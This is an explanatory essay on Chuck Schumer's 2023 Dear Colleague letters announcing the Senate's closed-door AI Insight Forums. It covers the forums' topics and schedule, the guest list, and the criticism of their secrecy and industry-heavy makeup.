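# Schumer's 2023 Dear Colleague Letters on the Senate AI Insight Forums

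## What Schumer had told senators by July 2023

On September 1, 2023, then Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, told his colleagues in a letter that the first of his "AI Insight Forums" would meet on September 13 (Senate Democrats, 2023). People remember the letter because the forums, nine closed-door meetings between U.S. senators and invited experts, were an unusual attempt by the Senate to learn about artificial intelligence (AI) before regulating it.

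The forums probably surprised few of the letter's recipients, because Schumer had announced them in a speech on June 21 and mentioned them in another letter on July 9. Since early June, he and three other senators had also been inviting all senators to private briefings on AI.

All three are what Congress calls "Dear Colleague" letters, after their usual greeting. A member signs one and circulates it to other members, most often to win support for a bill or rally opposition to one, and sometimes to tell them about a coming event. It may go to a whole chamber or only to one party, and typically runs to a page or two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Dear Colleague" Letters* (2011).

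Schumer's letters carried more weight than most because he was Majority Leader. The senators of the majority party elect the Majority Leader, who works with the committee chairs to schedule bills for the Senate floor. The leader also has the right to speak first in debate, and so can offer amendments before anyone else, according to the U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders*. In *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a 'moment of revolution'*, Jalonick (2023) called Schumer's hands-on part in AI legislation unusual because Senate leaders usually leave drafting bills to individual senators or committees.

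In April 2023, Schumer proposed a framework that would require companies to let independent experts test AI systems before release and to give users the results, according to Fox News' *Top Senate official warns Congress to 'move quickly' on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023). On May 16, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a Senate panel to regulate his industry. The next day, Schumer met three other senators in his office to start on a bill.

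The three had all dealt with AI before, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and an engineer, had founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019 with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, took Portman's place in the caucus when Portman retired, and had been the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel since 2017. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and a former Marine, had been Schumer's chief Republican partner on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing. Schumer wanted to repeat that success with AI, but lawmakers had worked on semiconductor bills for years, whereas AI, in Young's words, "hit most of us like a big bang". Portman told Bloomberg Government that the group of four encouraged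 him and that he couldn't say it was normal.

Schumer needed Republican support because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Rounds said in Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023) that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" and only wanted to give other senators' ideas a place to come together. In their May 2024 report, the four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, gave another reason for working outside the committees, which was that AI is too broad for any one committee's jurisdiction.

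### The June letter and the three briefings

The group's first joint letter went out on June 6, over the signatures of all four. Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) invited senators to three "bipartisan Senators-only briefings" and gave each one a question to answer:

1. Where is AI today? The senators promised an overview of what the technology could do and where people were already using it.
2. What is the frontier of AI, and how does the United States keep its lead? This briefing would look at how the technology might develop over the next decade.
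3. How do the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies use AI, and what do they know about its use by adversaries? This one would be classified.

In the letter, the four asked their colleagues to come and learn, because experts had "repeatedly" told them that AI would affect national security, classrooms and the workforce. The letter does not mention forums or a bill. Schumer made the case more strongly on the Senate floor the same day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, arguing that elected representatives could no more ignore AI than they could ignore national security, job creation or civil liberties. He was still using that comparison in September. Axios took the classified session as a sign that lawmakers were getting serious, but expected that significant policy would still be hard to make.

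The first briefing took place on June 13. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2023) introduced the speaker as Antonio Torralba, head of the AI and decision-making faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The session was elementary, and the Washington Examiner's *'AI 101' briefing draws strong interest from senators* reported that senators who attended called it "AI 101". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, summed up what he took to be the general view, that AI "can make our lives better if it doesn't kill us first". The following day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*, Schumer described the mood as "a mix of urgency and humility", and he went on to use the word "humility" often when discussing AI.

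The classified briefing was third on the June list but took place second, on July 11. The speakers included Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, according to SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023). Attendance was voluntary, and a majority of senators came, though accounts of the number differ. Rounds told Fox News that 59 senators attended, while Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* put the number at about 70.

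The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* reported that senators left the briefing divided over whether and how to regulate AI. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, was "more concerned than ever" and wanted legislation. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, said he did not want to ignore the risks or "squelch" the technology with regulation. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, wanted guardrails but doubted that American rules could solve the problem, since another country could still develop whatever the United States forbade.

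The last briefing, on July 26, dealt with the future of the technology. Schumer had named three presenters in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*: Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, Sethuraman Panchanathan, the head of the National Science Foundation, and Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Geri Richmond, an under secretary at the Energy Department, joined them at the briefing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took from it a message about the "need to invest", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023). The four senators wrote in their 2024 report that the series had culminated in the classified briefing. That was the plan in June, but the classified briefing took place before the one on July 26.

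### The speech of June 21

Schumer announced the forums at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, eight days after the first briefing. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he described his proposal as "one part on framework, one part on process".

The framework outlined aims for legislation and contained no bill text. Schumer made innovation its "north star" and attached four conditions, whose initials spell SAFE: security, for the country and for workers' livelihoods; accountability, for harms such as biased hiring or the unpaid use of artists' work; foundations, meaning the protection of the country's democracy, above all its elections; and explainability, meaning that users should be able to find out in simple terms why a system gave its answer. He left out the outside testing he had proposed in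 April.

Schumer argued for the forums partly because Congress had so little to go on. Lawmakers could draw on a long history of their own legislation on labor, health care or defense, but with AI, he said, "experts aren't even sure which questions policymakers should be asking". He thought committee hearings were a poor way to find out, because they begin with opening statements and then each member asks questions for five minutes at a time, each on a different issue. Schumer argued that if Congress relied on hearings, it would not arrive at the right policies, and "by the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new".

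In a forum, the experts would do most of the talking while the legislators listened. Schumer wanted developers, executives, scientists, workers, advocates and national security specialists, including skeptics, at one table to debate subjects ranging from copyright to "doomsday scenarios" and look for consensus. At a press briefing later that day, transcribed in Rev's *Chuck Schumer Talks About the Importance of Understanding AI* (2023), he said that experts who sat down together could do in a few days what might take months or years if senators went to each of them separately.

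This argument is fairly persuasive about format. Witnesses at a hearing mostly answer senators, and five minutes leaves little time to follow up on a technical answer. The argument about speed is weaker, because committees could hold hearings immediately and were already doing so. The Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on July 25, seven weeks before the first forum met.

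In July, Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* gave another reason for avoiding hearings, one that Schumer had left out of his speech. The forums would let senators ask basic questions without fear of looking ignorant. Jalonick recalled that senators were mocked for their simple questions to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, at a 2018 hearing. The forums would spare them this only if the public was not watching, and in June Schumer had not said whether it would be. When an interviewer at the event asked how people could take part, he replied, "We intend to be an open process", according to the CSIS (2023) transcript. He then talked about inviting different groups, so by "open" he probably meant a wide choice of guests.

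Schumer took care not to offend the committees. He told the CSIS audience that they "must continue to be the key drivers" of Congress's response. At the press briefing, he promised that the forums would not "replace or supplant" the committees and would give them "the fuel they need" to draft good laws. He had asked the committee chairs the week before to look for common ground on AI with the senior Republican on each committee. Asked at CSIS how long legislation would take, he declined to set a deadline but said that "months would be the proper timeline," rather than days, weeks or years.

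### The July letter and the IBM event

Senators next read about the forums on July 9, in a letter that Schumer signed alone. The letter covered the Senate's business after the Independence Day recess, and the fourth of its seven paragraphs was about AI (Senate Democrats, 2023). There, Schumer wrote that he intended to build on his SAFE Innovation Framework and reminded senators of the classified briefing two days later. "In the coming months", he wrote, the Senate would begin to host top AI experts at the forums. The legislators' job was to listen and to turn what they learned into law, "with our committees continuing to serve as the key drivers". He encouraged his colleagues to attend but did not give dates, the number of meetings or the names of guests.

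Schumer's assurance to the committees repeats his June speech almost word for word, so he clearly wanted the chairs to hear it. The rest of the July letter is less careful to avoid partisanship. In the speech, he had placed AI "outside the typical partisan fights of Congress", and the June letter bore the names of two Republicans. In the July letter, he thanks his readers for "working as a united front" and accuses "the extreme MAGA right" of having captured the Supreme Court. He was evidently writing to his own party, and a Republican senator looking for information about the forums would have had to read through a good deal of partisan language first.

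Schumer gave more details on July 17 to investors, startup founders and journalists at IBM's offices in Manhattan. He said he would organize nine forums with Heinrich, Rounds and Young in September and October. "Humility is our watchword", he said, according to Tech Brew's *Chuck Schumer seeks to understand AI before Congress regulates it* (2023). He was blunter about hearings than in June, when he had said they still had an essential role. "Frankly, congressional hearings won't work in this regard", he said, and he said the five-minute question "may sound good back home".

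Schumer was also tentative about the contents of a future law. He told Tech Brew that the forums would show which parts of his framework could attract broad agreement and which would be harder. On explainability, which he had called perhaps the most important issue of all, he said that Congress would have to rely on expertise like that in the room, "because we don't know it ourselves". One of those experts, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna, supported Schumer's approach and used the occasion to argue that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI.

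Axios was less enthusiastic about the plan. It noted that recent AI hearings had received generally good reviews and that most Americans might not easily see how a forum differed from a hearing. In June, Schumer had spoken of getting into the specifics of legislation in the fall. The forums would now take up the fall, so Axios thought a comprehensive AI law was unlikely to move forward before 2024 at the earliest. It added that the forums would probably finish after ChatGPT's first anniversary. The last one met on December 6, six days after that anniversary.

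## The letter of September 1, 2023

The letter is dated September 1, 2023, at the end of the August recess, and only Schumer signed it. No August letter signed by all four senators who ran the forums is known. The only known letter with all four signatures is the June 6 invitation, which was about the briefings.

News organizations differ by a day on when the letter went out. Fox News reported that Schumer wrote to Senate Democrats on Friday morning, September 1. The Hill's *Schumer to blame House Republicans for any government shutdown* (2023) gave the day as Thursday, which would be August 31.

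MeriTalk (2023) reported that Politico had obtained the letter to Senate Democrats, and The Hill also said it was addressed to Schumer's "Democratic colleagues". The text that Senate Democrats published leaves little doubt that it was written for them. Schumer began with his party's efforts to lower costs and praised the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law on climate, energy and drug prices. He then listed four recent steps by the Biden administration, on Medicare drug prices, wages in clean energy, overtime pay and student debt. He wanted Americans to know "that Democrats have led the way".

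Schumer then set out the Senate's work for September. Government funding would run out on September 30, so his first concern was to pass spending bills and stop "House Republican extremists" from forcing a shutdown. The Senate would also keep confirming Biden's judges. After these items, Schumer gave AI one paragraph. The Hill and MeriTalk led their reports with the shutdown, while Fox News led with AI.

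Schumer offered the forums to "all Senators" in a letter to his own party. Republicans could have heard about the first forum from Rounds and Young, or from Schumer's September 5 floor speech, which repeated parts of the letter's AI paragraph. The four organizers wrote in their 2024 report that they had invited all their colleagues and relevant staff, so this letter can't have been the only invitation.

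As in July, a partisan letter was an odd place to discuss the forums. On September 7, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, Schumer warned that "nothing will happen" if AI became a partisan issue. But a Majority Leader's letter at the end of a recess is mainly a work plan for his own side, and the forums were part of that plan.

### The paragraph on AI

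Schumer wrote that on September 13 he would convene the first of a series of bipartisan forums, where senators could learn about a "rapidly growing technology".

He then described the guests as "the leading minds in AI", including developers, advocates for civil rights and workers, researchers and "other key thinkers". He did not mention company executives, although he had included them in his June speech. Axios had also reported four days before the letter that several of the most famous executives would attend. The guests were to "lay a foundation for action on AI".

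In the fourth sentence, Schumer wrote of "real bipartisan interest in developing a comprehensive AI framework". He already had his own framework, so he probably meant legislation that Congress had yet to develop, or at least a detailed plan for it. Its purpose would be to "bolster and accelerate AI innovation in a safe and responsible way", which put innovation first, as he had in June. Fox News took the letter as a sign that Schumer was serious about regulating AI, but he did not use the word "regulation" in it.

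In the fifth sentence, Schumer wrote that the forums would build on the committees' "longstanding work" by "supercharging the Senate's typical process", so that the Senate could stay ahead of AI's development. He had twice called the committees the "key drivers" of AI legislation, but he left that phrase out this time. He also did not explain how a meeting of experts would make a committee work faster.

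Schumer was clearer about the roles of the forums and the committees on September 5. According to the Congressional Record (2023), he told the Senate that "the real legislative work will come in committees" and that the forums would provide the "nutrient agar". Nutrient agar is a jelly used to grow bacteria, and he meant the facts that the committees needed. Two days later, he said the committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI.

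Axios (2023) reported that Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the first forum was speeding up her committee's work by gathering a lot of input from important people. This only modestly supports Schumer's claim, because she said it before anyone could know whether a bill would result.

Near the end of the paragraph, Schumer wrote that AI would be one of the most difficult things the Senate had undertaken, but that senators could not "behave like ostriches in the sand". The last sentence made his usual comparison of AI with national security, job creation and civil liberties. He had used the ostrich image in his June speech, and he used it again on the floor on September 5 and at the first forum. There, in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he explained that when problems were this hard, Congress's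 natural reaction had been to ignore them and let someone else do the job.

Schumer mentioned AI once more, in the next paragraph of the letter. He listed subjects on which the Senate had a chance to advance legislation in "the remaining months of this year", including insulin prices, cannabis banking, aid to Ukraine and rail safety. AI was the last subject he named before "and more". He added that none of this legislation could progress on the Senate floor without bipartisan cooperation.

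Schumer left open the possibility that an AI bill would advance in 2023. But on September 12, Heinrich said that he did not expect any AI safeguards to be finished by the end of the year and hoped that a package would pass in 2024, according to MeriTalk. Heinrich's timetable was more realistic, because the forums were supposed to inform the legislation and most had yet to take place.

### What Schumer left out

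In the letter, Schumer said when the first forum would be held and roughly what kinds of people would attend. He did not mention that it would be closed to the public or that most senators would not be allowed to speak. He also left out the number of forums, their topics and the names of the three senators organizing them with him. These details came from other sources, some of them before the letter.

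Axios had already reported the date in the letter on August 28, citing unnamed sources who said that the first forum would be held behind closed doors on September 13 and that Schumer, Heinrich, Young and Rounds would lead the series. VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* reported an announcement that the press and public could not attend, but that the organizers would issue a summary afterwards. It noted that Schumer had not mentioned this when he described the forums at IBM in July.

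Schumer's remarks did little to clarify this point. On September 5 he promised "an open discussion", presumably meaning a frank one. A week later, Rounds said more directly that some guests might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that later ones could be public, according to Axios, but all nine were private.

Accounts of the first forum's planned length also differed. In July, Schumer said the guests would "spend a whole day batting this around", according to VentureBeat's *Senate will get crash course in AI this fall, says Schumer*. In August, Axios' sources expected the forum to last two to three hours. By September 12, Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that it would last at least six hours.

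Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described two three-hour sessions with a break for lunch. Schumer would moderate the morning session, with all 22 guests present, and Rounds the afternoon session, after some of the chief executives had left. Schumer had asked those leaving to send a high-ranking deputy.

Axios also obtained a copy of the schedule, which described the forums as "a dialogue between experts" rather than a traditional hearing or briefing. The four organizers would guide the discussion with questions, but other senators could not make remarks or question the guests. MeriTalk reported that the same rule applied to their staff, although the organizers encouraged everyone to attend. According to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, senators could submit questions in writing.

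Schumer had hinted at this rule. At IBM he said the experts would talk to one another and answer questions "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". On September 7 he said he hoped senators would "come, listen, learn, and then act". But a senator could easily have read both remarks as a request for humility, and Schumer did not say in either that 96 of the 100 senators could not ask a question aloud.

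The rule also weakens Schumer's case against hearings. The forums avoided the five-minute limit on each senator's questions by giving the four organizers more time and the other senators none. The others could not follow up in the room on an answer they didn't understand or believe.

The experts also had little time to speak. If the 22 guests had shared the three-hour morning equally, each would have had about eight minutes, minus the moderators' time. Rounds told Seddiq that the organizers would ask them to be "quick and to the point". Some later forums were just as crowded. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record of the series by the news site Tech Policy Press, the fourth forum had two hours for sixteen guests, and some of them felt rushed.

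### The topics announced and the forums held

Schumer had listed ten topics in the published text of his June 21 speech. In July, Axios and VentureBeat reported the same eight topics from the IBM event. VentureBeat also reported a general "kickoff" forum, which would bring the total to the planned nine. The table shows these lists beside the forums that took place, with titles from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and dates from Miller. The columns match only approximately.

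| Schumer's speech, June 21 | Reports from July | Forum held |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the right questions | Kickoff forum | 1. Inaugural Forum (September 13) |
| AI innovation | Not listed | 2. Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI (October 24) |
| Workforce | Workforce issues | 3. AI and the Workforce (November 1) |
| Use cases and risk management | High-risk AI models | 4. High Impact Uses of AI (November 1) |
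| AI's role in our social world | Elections and democracy | 5. Elections and Democracy (November 8) |
| Privacy and liability | Privacy | 6. Privacy and Liability (November 8) |
| Transparency, explainability and alignment | Transparency and explainability | 7. Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright (November 29) |
| Copyright and intellectual property | Copyright | Part of forum 7 |
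| Guarding against doomsday scenarios | Existential risks | 8. Safeguarding Against AI Risks (December 6) |
| National security | National security | 9. National Security (December 6) |

Schumer kept to his June list fairly closely. The loosest match is "AI's role in our social world", a very broad topic that became a forum on elections. Innovation is missing from the July reports, but the reporters may have left it out. On September 5, Schumer listed it first among the topics of the later forums.

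The fourth forum's subject changed from "use cases" in June to "high-risk AI models" in July and back to uses in November. A rule about models would apply to a powerful system whatever people did with it, while a rule about uses would apply to software that decides who gets a loan, for example. At the IBM event, Krishna had argued for regulating uses. The forum did concentrate on uses, such as those in finance and health care, but there is no sign that the organizers chose the title to take his side.

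"Alignment", which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, was also regrouped. In June, Schumer had grouped it with transparency, but by December it was part of the eighth forum, which Miller listed as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*, Schumer said on the morning of that forum that it would deal with long-term risks and how to guard against doomsday scenarios. The four senators' 2024 report uses the milder title shown in the table.

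The schedule changed much more than the topics did. All nine forums were due to be finished by the end of October, but by then Schumer had held only two, almost six weeks apart. The organizers held the other seven on four days between November 1 and December 6. Three of those days had two forums each.

Only the November 29 forum combined two topics from Schumer's June list. In his opening remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that the organizers had considered two separate discussions of an hour and a half each, but chose a single three-hour forum because transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright were "intertwined". He expected the first half to focus mostly on copyright and intellectual property, and the second mostly on transparency and explainability. The merger therefore did not reduce the time for either topic. Without the merger, there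 would have been ten forums, one for each topic on the list.

The topics overlap considerably. Companies train generative AI on large amounts of text, music and images, much of it copyrighted. Copyright owners can't easily object or ask for payment if they don't know what a company has used. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Miller that AI companies had copied most of the content on news websites, but that nobody knew the full extent because the companies did not disclose their training material.

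Intellectual property is also an argument against transparency, because AI companies have secrets to protect. Schumer said at the forum that forcing them to reveal too much could stifle innovation and help America's adversaries. He still wanted explainability to be a top priority. In July, he had told Tech Brew that solving it "could unlock the key to a lot of other things, like intellectual property".

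## How the closed-door plan was received in 2023

The letter drew little reaction. Fox News and Fortune both quoted its paragraph on AI, but mainly to introduce the forums. Fox News added praise from Young and a warning from Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that Democrats might regulate AI so heavily that China would take the lead. Cruz had said this after the classified briefing in July, not in response to the letter. Fortune's *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) quoted the line about ostriches, then described the "backlash" over the guests and the closed doors.

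The forums caused much more argument, some of it before the letter went out. On August 30, Igelsrud's *ACTION ITEM re* (2023) urged supporters of a petition with 25,000 signatures to call Schumer and complain that the guest list left out people from the arts. Most of the criticism came in the week of the first forum, and much of it was about details that Schumer had left out of the letter.

### Secrecy

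Critics objected to closed doors before the forums began. On June 15, two days after the first senators-only briefing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, wrote to Schumer to protest against private briefings. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open", they wrote. According to the passages in VentureBeat, they supported his aim of a bipartisan law but wanted public hearings. They also wanted Congress to record and publish any risks senators had identified in AI systems.

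Schumer announced the forums six days later, so the June letter was not about them. But its argument fits the forums better than the briefings, because at the forums senators would hear from companies with much to gain or lose from the law under discussion. The Center was still interested in the subject in 2026.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, told the Washington Examiner in September that if "tech billionaires" wanted to lobby for rules that would protect their near-monopolies, they could do it in public (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Associated Press, 2023). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress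 had "always conducted its business in the sunshine" (*Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum*, Washington Examiner, 2023). She was exaggerating, since senators had attended three private briefings on AI that summer.

Rounds's main defense was that guests would be more candid in private. He also told NBC News that closed doors would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and make lawmakers comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. The last reason didn't apply to most senators, who could not ask questions aloud.

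Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House adviser, called the closed-door format a tradeoff. He told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they are not confined to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said". He accepted an invitation to the second forum.

There is little evidence of how much candor the senators gained by closing the doors. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cites an attendee who said that Musk raised existential risks, Zuckerberg brought up open-source AI, whose developers let others use and modify it, and Krishna opposed licensing. None of these views was secret, since Krishna had argued for regulating uses of AI in July, and Musk and Zuckerberg made similar points to reporters on the day of the forum, according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg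 visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023). The guests may have been franker about other things, but without a transcript outsiders can't tell.

Some committee chairs were uneasy about the closed format but tolerated it. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, said he generally preferred open meetings but that this one was more informal and "not a bad step, at this moment", according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023). Michigan Public (2023) reported that Cantwell said she did not understand why the meeting was closed but found it helpful. She promised more public hearings in her own committee.

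### The guest list

VentureBeat published the names of all 22 guests. The table groups them by sector.

| Sector | Guests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of technology companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Clem Delangue (Hugging Face), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Alex Karp (Palantir), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Elon Musk (X and Tesla), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 10 |
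| Former chief executives of technology companies | Bill Gates (Microsoft), Eric Schmidt (Google) | 2 |
| Trade associations | Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association), Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association) | 2 |
| Labor unions | Elizabeth Shuler (AFL-CIO), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) | 3 |
| Civil rights organizations | Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 2 |
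| Nonprofits concerned with technology | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology) | 2 |
| Universities | Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley) | 1 |

Current and former technology leaders made up 12 of the 22, or 55 percent. Miller put the share at around 60 percent. Counting the two trade associations, industry had 14 places.

This objection was about what the letter said as well as what it left out. Schumer invited all the kinds of people the letter named, but someone who read only the letter would not have expected technology executives to outnumber everyone else.

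Several critics thought Congress was taking advice from the people it should be regulating. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican who did not attend, compared the forum to legislators meeting beer distributors to solve problems with alcohol, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans*. Rubio, who also did not attend, said he was not surprised that people who ran big companies favored regulation, "because they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators".

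Rubio's point is more useful because it gives a reason to distrust the forum's best-known result. Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and reported that they all raised their hands. If rules would hurt small competitors more than large companies, the executives' support is weak evidence that those rules would protect the public. Hawley added that executives liked regulation in general but balked at specific proposals.

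Rounds replied that the guests "compete with one another" and had differing views. They did differ on licensing, which Microsoft supported and IBM opposed, according to Jalonick and O'Brien. But this doesn't fully answer Rubio, because large companies could compete and disagree about licensing and still share an interest in keeping smaller rivals out.

Outside Congress, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, wrote that this was the group to assemble if Senate staff wanted pictures with celebrities, according to Lazzaro. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and found it hard to imagine such a group representing the broader public.

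Other critics wanted more places for particular groups. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Axios it would have liked more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organizations. In November, when Schumer invited the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI to the fourth forum, Fight for the Future (2023) said he had initially excluded civil rights groups from his discussions, though the September list included the leaders of two civil rights organizations.

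More than 70 artists who use generative AI also asked to be heard, in a letter to Schumer and Congress that Creative Commons' *An Open Letter from Artists Using Generative AI* introduced on September 7. In it, they mostly defended their work against the charge that it amounts to typing prompts or stealing from others. They argued that AI tools make art accessible to people without money, connections or able bodies, but they also shared the worry that corporations would use technology to exploit artists. Schumer had promised to include scientists, advocates and community leaders, and the artists wrote that this "must mean including artists like us", according to the full text in Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023). The letter had 191 signatures by September 29.

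Creative Commons, which offers free licenses for sharing creative work and helped the artists write the letter, noted that Schumer had invited the film studios' association and the Writers Guild but no artist who used generative AI. Igelsrud's complaint was broader, as she wanted more people from the arts in general, including journalists, authors and illustrators. Schumer could not have satisfied everyone with 22 places, but he could have given fewer of them to executives.

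Schumer called the group "balanced and diverse" in a floor speech on September 12, according to Axios. Young called Warren's and Hawley's criticism "unhelpful" and asked whom they would add. Fight for the Future and the artists had already made suggestions. Hawley dismissed the inclusion of guests from outside the industry as an attempt to improve appearances.

Schumer also had supporters. Bagchi (2023), a vice president of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, wrote to him on September 8 to welcome the mix of large companies, small businesses and civil society. The group had asked Congress earlier that year to listen to small AI businesses, and Bagchi cited Hugging Face as one that Schumer had included. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent and frequent critic of corporations, told the Washington Examiner that an exchange of ideas was "fine". Cruz, who was investigating whether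 technology companies suppressed conservative content, said Congress should hear from everyone and decide for itself.

Raji, the only academic invited, gave a more guarded defense. She told Jalonick and O'Brien that the organizers had taken "a lot of care" to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be". She is a better witness on this than Bagchi because she was there and studies harms that the companies' products cause. But she was describing the discussion, which could be balanced even if the group invited was not.

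Axios (2023) reported that Schumer promised to invite smaller companies to later forums. The second forum still had 12 industry executives, five academics, three members of civil society and one labor leader, according to Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress*. On the day of the second forum, 24 organizations wrote to Schumer asking him to put workers' rights at the center of the debate. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first but glad that later ones had included more diverse voices.

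### Silent senators and the committees

Schumer's letter did not mention that most senators would be barred from asking questions at the forums. Warren thought this ban made the forums worse than a hearing, where witnesses sometimes testify under oath "and senators get to ask them tough questions". The day before the forum, she had called for an investigation into claims that Musk limited the Ukrainian military's access to his Starlink satellite service. Michigan Public reported that she then sat in the same room as Musk but could not ask him about the claims.

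That question had nothing to do with AI policy, so Schumer could have cited it to justify the rule. But the rule also prevented relevant questions. John Thune of South Dakota, the second-ranking Republican, complained to NBC News that senators had "no opportunity to be heard" and called the format inefficient. He hoped the Senate would eventually use its regular process.

Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice before a group discussion. Kennedy said senators could not learn much from such short presentations, according to Communications Daily. The discussion afterwards did, however, let guests answer one another.

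In *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, agreed that lawmakers should sometimes just listen instead of making remarks and leaving. But it thought prepared statements by chief executives were of limited use if the aim was to let senators ask questions without looking uninformed, and it wanted more dialogue at later forums.

Critics who feared for the committees had a weaker case. Young said the forums would keep the committees and their members "in the driver's seat" on legislation. He gave the same statement to Fox News and VentureBeat. It was a reasonable answer on the committees, but he did not mention the closed doors, which VentureBeat had asked him about.

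Blumenthal, who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, was a helpful ally to Schumer because he had as much reason as anyone to resent the forums. He and Hawley had just proposed an independent body to license AI companies. He told NBC News that Schumer had encouraged their work and that nobody was supplanting the committees. After the first forum, he said it "is not designed to produce legislation" and that his subcommittee would do that. He also hoped every executive who attended the forum would testify before the subcommittee under oath.

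On this point the critics were objecting to something Schumer had not proposed, since the forums had no power to draft or approve a bill. The forums could still take senators' time and public attention away from the committees, which seems to have been part of Thune's concern. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, where most of them could only listen.

### Delay

Schumer wrote in the letter that the forums would help the Senate "stay ahead of AI's rapid development", so critics who thought the forums would slow the Senate down were disputing one of his main arguments for holding them.

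They had some evidence. In June, Axios (2023) reported that some experts said workable policies were already within reach. The Washington Examiner estimated that the Senate would have held about a dozen AI hearings by the end of the week of the first forum. Senators Warren and Graham also had a bill to create a technology regulator with licensing powers, and Hawley and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had proposed banning deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates in political advertisements. The German Marshall Fund rejected the idea that Congress was "starting from scratch" and wanted the forums to look at how agencies could enforce existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and competition.

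Warren, Graham and Hawley were promoting their own bills, so they had an interest in saying that the time for study was over. Kennedy was less committed to a particular approach, but he was no more hopeful. Asked whether the process would lead to meaningful legislation, he told Communications Daily, "No. I've been here seven years", and pointed out that Congress had still not passed a meaningful law on online privacy.

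Schumer answered that haste could also do harm. "The EU went too fast", he said after the first forum, referring to the European Union's AI Act, which was then nearly complete. The example was odd because Adobe's general counsel told Jalonick and O'Brien that his company had been talking to Europe about AI rules for four years. It also fits poorly with Schumer's June argument against hearings, in which he warned that AI would change before Congress could act.

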